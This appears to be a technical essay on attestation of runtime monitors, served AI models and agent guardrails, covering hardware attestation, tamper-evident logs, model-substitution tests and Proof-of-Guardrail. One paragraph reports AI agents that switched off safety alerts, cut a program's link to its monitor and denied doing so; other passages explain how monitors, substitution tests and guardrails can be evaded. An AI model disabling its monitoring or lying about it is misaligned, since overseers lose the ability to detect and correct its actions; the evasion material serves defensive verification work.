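| The monitor receives every event, in order | An attacker deletes the line that reports `send` | Evidence that the reporting code is intact, but not that every event arrived |
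| The customer receives the current verdict | An attacker resends yesterday's verdict | A signing key tied to the monitor, which can sign the verdict with a nonce |

Choosing the right specification still requires judgement and review. Checking that the code follows it is a technical problem, and NASA's Copilot shows how much of this checking can be done by automatic proof.

### Proving that a monitor follows its specification

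Copilot is a language for writing monitors. Its compiler turns a short specification into C code, which NASA has used on experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each C program the compiler produces instead of proving that the compiler works for every possible specification.

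One of their examples is a thermostat. The monitor averages the last five temperatures, calls a function named `heaton` if the average is below 18°C, and calls `heatoff` if it is above 21°C. All five temperatures start at 19.5°C. If the next reading is 38.2°C, the average becomes

(4 × 19.5 + 38.2) ÷ 5 = 23.2

and the monitor should call `heatoff`. If the reading after that is 5.9°C, the average falls to 20.5°C and the monitor should call neither function.

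The specification describes an endless stream of temperatures, but the C program keeps only the last five in an array. CopilotVerifier uses a three-part proof to show that the two behave identically. It constructs a bisimulation, which is a matching between their states that every step preserves.

1. The two start in matching states. Here, the tool checks that all five initial values are 19.5.
2. If they are in matching states and receive the same new reading, they end up in matching states again.
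3. In each such step, they call the same functions with the same values.

Together, these facts cover a run of any length. The tool treats the five stored values and the new reading as unknowns and passes the resulting formulas to an automatic solver, rather than trying individual temperatures. For the thermostat, the initial state requires 5 small proofs and the step requires 44, of which 30 show that the program never reads or writes outside its array.

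The tool found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C code for a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 instead of 0 when the input was zero. Attestation could not have revealed this, since the bug was in the approved code.

The proof by Scott and colleagues still relies on the correctness of Clang, the compiler that translates the C code into the form they analyse, and of the tool that models that form. They check the code with Clang's optimisations switched off, but users may switch them on for the final program. The reference value has to come from the final program, so a customer needs a record of how the supplier compiled it from the verified C code.

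The proof also does not cover the functions that the monitor calls, because the user writes those. If `heatoff` contains a mistake, the heating can stay on even though the monitor called the function at the right moment. For a security monitor, the equivalent is an alarm function that never sends the alarm. Its code should be part of the measurement, and somebody has to test it separately.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors checked this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team included the proof in its safety case, along with randomised tests for crashes and for time and memory limits. CopilotVerifier took just under a year to build, so this kind of assurance is practical for a specialised monitoring language. A monitor written by hand in an ordinary language would be much harder to verify.

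### Getting events in and verdicts out

A correct, unaltered monitor is of little use if it doesn't receive the events. Mifsud's hashes would reveal the deletion of a line of code that reports events only if the list included the chat program's own classes, so those classes belong on the list too.

Events can also disappear on the way to the monitor. If the chat program numbers and authenticates each event, a monitor that receives events 1, 2 and 4 can detect that event 3 is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal a missing last event, because no later event exposes the gap. The program can solve this by sending its event count at fixed intervals. None of these measures detects a code-reuse attack that jumps past the line of code that reports the event. Detecting that would need the attested traces described in the previous section.

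The customer also has to be able to distinguish a quiet monitor from a dead one. Many monitors send a message only when they find a violation, so an attacker can hide a violation by blocking that message. It is safer for the customer to request a verdict regularly. For the nonce 3391, the monitor might sign

3391 ‖ specification 6ad0 ‖ events 1–1,204 ‖ inconclusive

The signature should come from a key that only the attested monitor can use. The customer then knows which rule the verdict refers to and how much of the run it covers. An attacker can still cut the connection, so the customer should treat a missing reply as a failure and investigate.

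### Why the order of measurement matters

A corrupt kernel can show the agent measuring the monitor a clean copy of it. Layered attestation therefore also measures the software beneath the monitor and combines the results. Copland is a language for describing such procedures, including which component measures what and in which order. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (Petz and Alexander, 2020) introduces Copland through the example of a remote virus checker, strengthening the evidence in stages.

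1. The verifier asks machine p to run its virus checker and return the result. The machine could simply lie.
2. The verifier adds a nonce and requires a signature. Nobody can now replay an old result or alter it on the way, but the checker itself may be corrupt.
3. An isolated part of the system, m, first hashes the operating system, the checker and its list of virus signatures. The checker runs afterwards.
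4. The verifier also requires evidence about the server that supplies the list, because a corrupt server could leave a virus out.

In simplified notation, the procedure in stage 3 is

```
@p {n} [ @m {n} [ hash checker → sign ] → run checker → sign ]
```

Here @p means "at machine p", {n} supplies the nonce, and each arrow means the step on its left must finish before the step on its right begins. Petz and Alexander wrote a compiler and a virtual machine for Copland, and used a proof assistant to check that both preserve this order.

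Suppose an attacker has corrupted the kernel to hide an altered monitor. If the verifier measures the monitor first, the attack can succeed as follows.

1. The agent measures the monitor. The corrupt kernel supplies the clean code, and the hash matches.
2. The attacker repairs the kernel.
3. The agent measures the kernel, which is now clean.

Both measurements match, although the monitor was never clean. If the agent measures the kernel first, the attacker has to repair the kernel before that measurement and corrupt it again before the agent measures the monitor. Thomas and colleagues consider this much harder, because restoring a kernel can be quick but corrupting one usually takes time. A full attestation of their system took 5.48 seconds on average, including 5.05 seconds for the kernel.

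The researchers do not claim to stop an attacker who can corrupt the kernel that quickly and knows when the attestation will happen. For other attackers, they used a tool that searches possible sequences of corruption and repair. The remaining attacks all exploited a circular dependency. The program that measures the kernel gets its information from the kernel, and the kernel checks that program's file before running it. A rootkit designed for this system could therefore defeat both checks.

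Thomas and colleagues propose to remove the circular dependency with AMD SEV-SNP, which divides a virtual machine's memory into privilege levels. The measuring program could read the kernel's memory directly, but the kernel could not access the measuring program's memory. They have not built this version. The one they built reduced message throughput by 1.3% when it attested every 15 seconds, so layered attestation can have low overhead.

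For the chat program, a sensible order is the boot measurements, the kernel, the JVM, the agent, the monitor and the instrumented program. The monitor should sign its verdict last.

Thomas and colleagues also avoid some measurements by starting a new process for each message, so that a malicious message cannot affect how the system handles the next one. A monitor cannot simply do the same, because it has to keep track of earlier events. For a rule as simple as the one about key exchange, a new process could handle each event and pass a small record of the current state to the next process. That record would need its own protection but would be far easier to check than the memory of a program that has been running for months.

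### Logs that survive a takeover

Once an attacker controls the kernel and the monitor, the customer can no longer trust new reports from the machine. Records from before the attack may still be useful if the attacker cannot rewrite them. Abela and colleagues protect these records with an adapted version of SealFS, a filesystem that makes changes to its logs detectable.

1. Before the system starts, the HSM generates a long random keystream. A copy goes to a separate, safe place.
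2. For each new log entry, the HSM takes the next piece of the keystream as a key and overwrites that piece with random data.
3. It uses the key to compute an HMAC over the entry, the name of the log, and the positions in the log and keystream. It then deletes the key.
4. The system stores the HMAC in a second log on another machine.
5. To check the logs, an auditor recomputes every HMAC with the saved copy of the keystream.

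Suppose entry 500 records that the chat program sent a message too early, and the attacker takes over the machine at entry 510. To change entry 500, the attacker would need a new HMAC, but the key for that entry no longer exists on the machine. Deleting the entry would leave a gap that the auditor would notice.

The keystream eventually runs out. If each entry uses 32 bytes, 1 GiB is enough for about 33.5 million entries. A monitor that logs 100 events per second would use that up in just under four days. An older method avoids this by computing each key from the previous one with a one-way function and then erasing the old key, so the machine stores only one key at a time. However, to check one entry, an auditor must first compute all the keys before it, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026).

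Both methods aim for what *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) calls forward authenticity, which means that an attacker who takes over a machine cannot change earlier entries and still produce a log that passes the check. The attacker can still destroy the log, so the paper recommends combining such a system with storage that nobody can rewrite. Entries that have not yet reached that storage remain at risk.

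Log entries written after the takeover cannot be trusted, because the HSM will authenticate a false entry just as it authenticates a false hash. The log does not show where the genuine entries end, so an auditor has to estimate that point from other evidence, such as the last layered attestation that succeeded. If the log contains the events as well as the verdicts, the auditor can then run a clean copy of the monitor on the earlier events and check whether it reaches the same verdicts.

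## Attesting the model that serves requests

A runtime monitor checks events that a developer can define exactly, but an AI model is harder to check from outside. If the supplier adds a model to the chat program to draft replies, the customer receives text that any of several models could have written. A customer who pays for a model with 70 billion weights needs evidence that this model, running on the declared software, wrote the reply.

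### What providers promise and what they do

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies model substitution, in which a provider covertly serves a different model from the one it advertises. A provider may do this because a smaller or quantized model costs less to run, or without intending to cheat, for instance by sending requests to a less busy variant at peak times.

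In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial endpoints (each a provider's access point for one model) with those of the Llama weights that Meta had published. The outputs of 11 endpoints followed a different distribution. This does not prove cheating, because different serving software can also change a model's outputs.

Providers make promises about privacy too. HD Moore, of the security company Dragos, tested them by planting fake secrets in two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake Amazon cloud keys for an empty account, so when somebody used a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached and that privacy settings were ignored.

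None of the three providers knew about its breach until the researchers reported it. At two of them, the stolen requests included some marked "zero data retention", meaning the provider should not routinely store them. Separately, the systems of one Chinese AI lab opened the addresses in more than half of the prompts it received, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

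OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes how OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded to such incidents. It dropped three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. The machine that receives a request can ignore its privacy flag, but attestation can provide evidence that the machine runs software with no code for storing prompts.

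### From boot to loaded weights

With trusted hardware, a provider can build up the evidence in this order.

1. A confidential virtual machine boots, and the processor records its measurements.
2. Software inside the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and checks it.
3. The virtual machine combines the GPU's report with a nonce and its own public key, and the processor signs the result.
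4. A key service checks all this evidence and releases the decryption key for the weights.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, hashes them and records the digest.
6. The provider publishes the reference values, and the customer's software compares them with the evidence before it sends a prompt.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the second step for NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA builds a unique identity key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it mixes a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that key to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA server whether any of them has been revoked. It then checks the GPU's report, which identifies the firmware and driver. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready"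 state.

*EnclaveX* (2026) adds that the GPU signs the verifier's nonce along with its evidence. The two reports cover different things.

| | CPU's report | GPU's report |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The virtual machine's firmware, kernel and whatever else its software records | The GPU's identity, firmware, driver and confidential mode |
| Who vouches for the key | The processor's maker | NVIDIA |
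| Does it identify the weights? | Only if the loading software records their digest | No |
| Does it identify the programs that the GPU runs? | Only through the measured software that launches them | No |

A GPU report alone therefore contains no information about which model is running. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

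The combination matters because a dishonest provider could otherwise send a genuine CPU report from one machine and a genuine GPU report from another, while an ordinary GPU did the work. Intel TDX reserves a field in the CPU's report for data that the virtual machine supplies. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, use this field to tie the GPU's report to the CPU's. With the nonce 6120 and invented digests, a virtual machine could compute

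g = H(GPU report) = 52ce

k = H(public key) = a904

report data = H(6120 ‖ 52ce ‖ a904) = 7b3d

The processor signs 7b3d together with the boot measurements. If the provider later swaps the GPU report or the public key, the verifier's calculation no longer gives 7b3d.

The hash shows that the virtual machine included this GPU report, but not that the virtual machine uses this GPU. The verifier relies on the measured software for that, which must fetch the report from the GPU it is about to use and stop if the check fails. A verifier should therefore check the CPU's measurements first and ignore the GPU's report if those measurements are wrong.

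### Releasing the key

The key service lets a model's owner send encrypted weights to a machine that someone else controls. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one version, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The protected machine requests a single-use challenge, then sends evidence that binds together the challenge, the measurement of its running software and a transport key. The key service checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the key to the weights so that only that machine can decrypt it.

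OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. Its public demonstration is much weaker evidence. The key service and the protected machine are both parts of one ordinary Python program, the attestation evidence is synthetic, and the 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. The tests cover the protocol's logic, so a team that passes them all still has to test its own hardware.

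Key release mainly protects the model's owner. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic separates the interests of three parties: the model owner wants to hide the weights, the data owner wants to hide the prompts and answers, and the service provider wants to assure both that it can access neither. Meeting these interests doesn't let the customer verify which model answered. A server could obtain the key for the approved 70-billion-weight model, leave that model idle and answer with a smaller one. The customer needs evidence that the measured software serves only the approved weights.

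### Hashing the weights as they load

A provider can supply that evidence in two ways. It can write the expected digest into the measured software, which refuses to load anything else. Or the software can hash whatever it loads and add the digest to a register. If the Merkle root of the weights is 8d5e, the TDX register reserved for applications becomes

RTMR3 = H(0000 ‖ 8d5e) = 31b7

A model digest built into the software is easier for customers to check, but each new model then changes the software's measurement. Recording the digest in a register instead lets the provider change models without rebuilding the software, but customers have to check one more value. In both cases, the digest should come from a signed manifest that also covers the tokenizer, template and settings.

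To avoid a time-of-check gap, the software should hash each piece of the model in protected memory and send those same bytes to the GPU. It should also refuse requests until it has checked the whole model. This wait adds about 70 seconds to each start for a 140 GB model.

A provider can serve the right weights and still save money by lowering the model's reasoning effort. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and the customer may pay for that reasoning. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tries to detect from outside whether an API delivers the promised effort. The weights' digest is the same at every effort level, so attestation can reveal reduced effort only if the measurements include the effort setting.

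The customer's software must also check the digest if the customer wants to know which model is running. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) presents a protocol in which the client and the protected machine agree on a temporary key and exchange encrypted messages. Its attestation step shows that the machine has a genuine H100 in confidential mode, which is good evidence for privacy but doesn't identify the model.

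Running a model in a TEE slows it modestly. Cai and colleagues served a Llama model with 8 billion weights from one H100, with and without a TEE. The TEE reduced throughput from 971 to 943 tokens per second (2.9%) with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15% with a single request. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the slowdown to encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU and to a delay each time the CPU starts a GPU program.

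### Several GPUs, and older ones

A 140 GB model needs at least two H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that using multiple H100s was a weak point, because the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between NVIDIA GPUs. Two protected H100s therefore had to exchange data through the host computer. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, but no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode at the time.

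By August 2026 this had changed enough for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) to measure such a system. The system's hardware encrypts the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs. The protection covers the weights, prompts, answers and intermediate results.

A customer should ask which GPUs a service uses, since "confidential mode" covers less on an H100 than on some other GPUs. The verifier should require a report from every GPU that holds part of the model, because one unprotected GPU could leak or alter the results.

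Older GPUs have no confidential mode. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applies Pioneer's timing method to the NVIDIA A100. The checksum uses every processing unit on the GPU and as many registers as possible, so an attacker's extra instructions would have to use slower memory, at about 30 cycles per access instead of 4.

SAGE's verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the same machine as the GPU, and its messages take about 500 nanoseconds to reach the GPU. This avoids the network delays that were a problem for Pioneer. Like Pioneer, SAGE requires exact knowledge of the hardware, but it also needs a trusted CPU and GPU driver. On current hardware, NVIDIA's attestation is the better choice.

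### What outsiders can inspect in deployed services

Apple set a pattern in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production server and list the image's measurement in a public log. The iPhone sends requests only to servers whose measurements appear in the log, so researchers can examine the software that receives the requests. But Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so its customers have no independent root of trust.

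*OpenPcc* (2026) argues that users should be able to verify the root of trust independently of the operator, and that the service should run on hardware anyone can buy. Its design attests CPUs and GPUs together on such hardware.

Anthropic describes a design that makes less evidence public. Measured boot with a TPM shows that a server runs code Anthropic has signed and reviewed, with debugging features disabled. This helps against an intruder or a single dishonest employee, but customers still have to trust Anthropic's review. The boot measurements cover the server's software, so verifying the weights would require a separate digest of them.

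Anthropic also relies on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that hosts the virtual machines. It explains that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an AI accelerator were not yet well established. NVIDIA's confidential mode offers an encrypted connection for NVIDIA GPUs, but a provider that uses other accelerators needs the makers of those accelerators to offer an equivalent.

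In September 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a separate installation. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log or export data. Until Cohere publishes it, a customer can compare a measurement with Cohere's reference value but cannot learn what the measured software does.

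Some smaller providers already publish their code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how an auditor compares the hardware's certificate with fingerprints of the public source code, while public logs preserve both for later checks. Two such providers, Phala and NEAR AI, nevertheless suffered attacks that became public in November 2026.

Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The attacker had first broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. A verifier should reject any server in such a mode, but it can do so only if the mode shows up in the measurements.

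At NEAR AI, the flaw was in the attested software itself, so correct measurements would not have warned customers. NEAR AI served models with SGLang, an open-source program that has an administrative route for updating the weights. Data sent to this route could run as code, and NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect the route. An attacker reached the route on one server through a second bug, this one in NEAR AI's proxy. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode.

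Open code did give outsiders a chance to notice the weakness. Miller reports that teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had pointed out the missing password in August but missed the two steps that turned this weakness into an attack. The only professional audit of this software had been a 2025 audit of dstack, a component that both providers use. A customer who values public code should therefore ask who has reviewed it and whether anybody fixed the problems they found.

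### Weights that change after loading

A weight-update route also creates a time-of-check gap. If an administrator uses it to replace the model in a running server, the digest recorded at load time no longer describes the model that answers requests. The provider should either remove the route from the measured software or have the software record a new digest with every update.

An attacker can also change weights without any such route. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows and flips bits. GPUHammer, which University of Toronto researchers published in 2025, flipped bits this way in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000.

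An attacker can ruin a model's performance by flipping a few bits in its weights. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier, cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. In language models with a billion weights, fewer than ten flips can be enough. A server that hashes its weights only at start-up won't detect later flips, even though they change the digest. Error-correcting memory repairs random errors, but Rahaman and colleagues consider it ineffective against flips that an attacker has chosen.

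BARE-AI monitors the model's behaviour instead of its weights. Counters in the AI chip collect statistics about each layer's output, such as how many values are zero and how widely they spread. A small classifier compares these with the normal pattern. If the classifier flags a possible attack, BARE-AI finds the layers that have shifted most and resets unusual weights to typical values.

Detection accuracy was up to 98% for image models and between 74% and 95% for language models. The repairs nearly restored the image models but only partly restored the language models. The design adds about 10% to response time, or 6% in a lighter setting, and less than 4% to chip area. A chip maker would have to build it in, so it cannot protect GPUs already in use.

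False alarms could also be a problem. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal runs would raise 50,000 false alarms a day on a server that handles a million requests a day. The server could respond to an alarm by hashing the weights again, but doing so 50,000 times a day would be impractical. Rehashing at random intervals, on the GPU if possible, is simpler and shows definitively whether the weights are the expected ones at the time of each check.

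### Testing the answers

Many providers offer no attestation, so their customers can only examine the answers. Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect when a provider secretly serves a quantized version of a model.

| Method | Result | How a provider can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the models' writing | 49% to 52% correct, no better than guessing | No need |
| Ask the model what it is | Reveals the family, but not the size or quantization | Add a hidden instruction to claim another name |
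| Run a benchmark | Scores were usually close: 78.2% and 77.8% for Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Recognise the questions and send them to the real model |
| Compare the distributions of many answers | Weak for small models, better for large ones | Substitute only some of the answers |
| Compare the probabilities the model assigned to each word | The most sensitive method | Withhold the probabilities |

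The classifier is more accurate when the differences are larger. In earlier work, it identified unrelated models about 98% of the time and different sizes of one model about 80% of the time. Word probabilities are more informative than text, but in March 2025, 4 of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed did not return them. This method also requires a copy of the approved model, which a customer cannot get if the model is proprietary.

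Comparing distributions fails in an instructive way. Let S(P, Q) be the average number of positions at which an answer from P and an answer from Q have the same token (a word or part of one). The test measures the distance

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 S(P, Q)

Suppose each answer is a single word. The approved model P answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the substitute Q answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Then

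S(P, P) = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

S(Q, Q) = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

S(P, Q) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

D = 0.82 + 0.68 − 1.48 = 0.02

The auditor then shuffles the two sets of answers together many times to see how large D gets by chance. If the provider uses the substitute for only a fifth of requests, "yes" appears 88% of the time, and D falls to 0.0008. D shrinks with the square of the share of requests that go to the substitute, so it is a twenty-fifth of its value under full substitution, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it.

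Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. With 20% substitution, their test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate they had set for an honest provider.

More recent tests are meant to estimate the mixture directly. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. Its test, run on 16 models from 10 families, is meant to identify the model behind a relay and estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute.

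### Why the same model gives different answers

An auditor with a copy of the approved weights could run the same prompts as the service and compare the text. This test is simpler, but it may be unreliable even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Cai and colleagues tried it with two small models and 100 prompts, and the text from the commercial services never exactly matched the text they generated themselves.

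The cause is probably how computers round numbers, together with differences in providers' software. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Both results are legitimate, though neither is exact.

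A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software and often the number of requests it handles together. Usually the differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token then follows from a different beginning. If this happened at just 0.5% of tokens, the chance that a 200-token answer would match throughout would be

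0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An auditor who required an exact match would therefore accuse honest providers. But an auditor who allows for small differences could miss quantization, which also causes small changes. The digest of the weights avoids this problem because it depends only on the stored numbers, not on any calculation with them.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, reveal more about its weights than its output text does. TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, uses these activations.

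1. While the provider's model writes an answer, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest activations from its last layer for every 32 tokens.
2. It encodes their positions and values in a polynomial and sends the coefficients with the answer.
3. An auditor with the same weights runs the prompt and finished answer through the model.
4. The auditor checks that the largest activations are in mostly the same positions and have nearly the same values.

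The tolerance in the last step allows for rounding. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token has 4,096 final activations of two bytes each, so storing them for 32 tokens would take 262,144 bytes. TOPLOC's fingerprint of the same 32 tokens takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of that. The auditor can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which TOPLOC's developers found to be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. In their tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

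The provider has to send a fingerprint with every answer before it knows which ones the auditor will check. If 20% of answers come from a substituted model, a random check of 100 will almost certainly catch it. At 1%, the chance is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Mixing models is therefore much less effective at hiding substitution from this check than from a test of distributions.

A provider could still generate the text with a small model, then run the large model over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. This takes less compute than generating the text with the large model. The auditor can partly counter this substitution by checking whether the large model would likely have chosen those tokens. The auditor also needs the weights and the customer's prompt, so the method suits open models better than proprietary ones and may conflict with privacy.

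### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each output, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that output from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any hardware, and the chance that a false proof will pass is negligible.

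The obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. In 2024, the zkLLM system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. If the run itself takes a tenth of a second, the proof takes about 9,000 times as long. The proof is small, at less than 200 kB, so the provider bears almost all of the burden.

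Rounding is a problem here too, because these proof systems work with whole numbers, and reproducing a GPU's floating-point rounding inside a proof takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore usually convert the model to whole-number arithmetic first. The proof then applies to the converted model, whose answers can differ slightly from those of the GPU version. Unless the provider also serves the converted model, the customer's proof is about a slightly different model from the one that answered.

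## Attesting the guardrail of an AI agent

A supplier can turn the model in the chat program into an AI agent by giving it tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. The agent can then search files, execute code and make payments. Attesting the model's weights does not show what the agent will do with these tools, so suppliers also run a guardrail to monitor the agent.

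The guardrail needs protection from the agent as well as from outside attackers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring during routine coding work. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team, and the other removed a program's link to its monitor and then denied doing so.

### Rules and classifiers

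Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing guardrail rules. One of their examples is for an agent whose user asks it to send $100 to Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a planned transfer. The check is a condition, and its exclamation mark means "not". If Bob is not a verified family member, the agent must wait until the user approves or stops the transfer. Other rules can end the task, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider its plan.

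AgentSpec works with LangChain, a common framework for building agents. It can intervene before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. For an agent that writes and runs code, checking the conditions took about 3 ms, compared with 25 seconds for an average run.

Wang and colleagues gave this agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). The paper reports "over 90%", which matches these counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent ran code without the requested flaw (333 ÷ 364 = 91%). The researchers based the rules on the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the rules would probably catch a smaller share of new kinds of risk.

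Rules work well for conditions that a developer can define exactly. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a reply is hateful, so suppliers often use a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes such a guardrail as a function

G: X × Y → 2^C

A guardrail takes a prompt from X and a reply from Y, and returns a set of categories from C, such as "violence" or "safe". One example is Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion weights that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

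A classifier has no exact specification, so nobody can prove it correct the way CopilotVerifier proves a small monitor correct. For a narrower test, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) marks out regions of harmful content in a classifier's internal representation of text and searches them for points that the classifier would accept. All three classifiers in the study accepted points in these regions. Some of these points may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the result does not show how often real harmful text gets through.

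### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a public guardrail but skips it or runs an altered version. Users cannot simply inspect the agent, because its system prompt (the model's standing instructions) may be a trade secret. The design therefore measures the guardrail and keeps the agent private.

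A public wrapper program, f, contains the guardrail and its settings. Everything that enters or leaves the agent has to pass through f.

1. The developer starts f in a TEE, which records its measurement, m.
2. f loads the private agent. The TEE has already taken the measurement, so m reveals nothing about the agent.
3. A user sends an input x. f runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response r.
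4. f computes the commitment d = Hash(x, r), and the TEE signs a document that contains m and d.
5. f returns r and the signed document to the user.

The user checks that the signature's certificates lead back to the TEE's provider, then compares m with a measurement computed from the public source code of f, and d with a hash of the x and r on the screen. If everything matches, the measured program committed to this response. The public code of f applies the guardrail before it returns a response, so the user can conclude that the guardrail ran, and no outside auditor has to see the agent.

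Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a small server inside the enclave, and this server applies the guardrail. The guardrails they tested were Llama Guard 3 and a fact checker called Loki, which extracts claims from a response and looks them up on the web.

They simulated three attacks, changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. The user's checks detected every change. This is good evidence that the software performs the checks correctly, but a sound hash and signature should catch such changes anyway. None of the simulations involved an agent trying to get around a genuine guardrail.

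The enclave added between 25% and 38% to the running times.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response in the same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 ms, and checking it took 5 ms. With Llama Guard, a user would wait about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The added delay comes from encryption and from the proxies that connect the enclave to the network. Individual times varied widely, so these figures are approximate.

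The server cost $0.192 per hour (about $138 a month), 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw for $0.0104 per hour (about $7.50 a month). The larger server is needed because a Nitro enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory, including a Linux kernel. A developer who already rents a large server would see a smaller increase.

### What a valid proof is worth

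A valid proof mainly supports one of the premises behind a trusted verdict, that the approved guardrail was running. The guardrail can still be wrong. In the content-safety test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe items, and the other 46% would reach the user with a valid proof.

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 responses are unsafe. The guardrail passed 89% of safe items in the test, so at those rates it would let through

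safe responses: 900 × 0.89 = 801

unsafe responses: 100 × 0.46 = 46

unsafe share: 46 ÷ (801 + 46) = 5.4%

For this agent, knowing that the guardrail ran lowers the chance that a response is unsafe from 10% to about 5.4%. This benefit depends on the developer not trying to defeat the guardrail. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can test harmful responses against a private copy until one passes. If each rewording independently had a 46% chance of passing, the chance of at least one of five passing would be 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95%. Rewordings of the same advice are not independent, but the developer can try far more than five. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents valid proofs with misleading advice.

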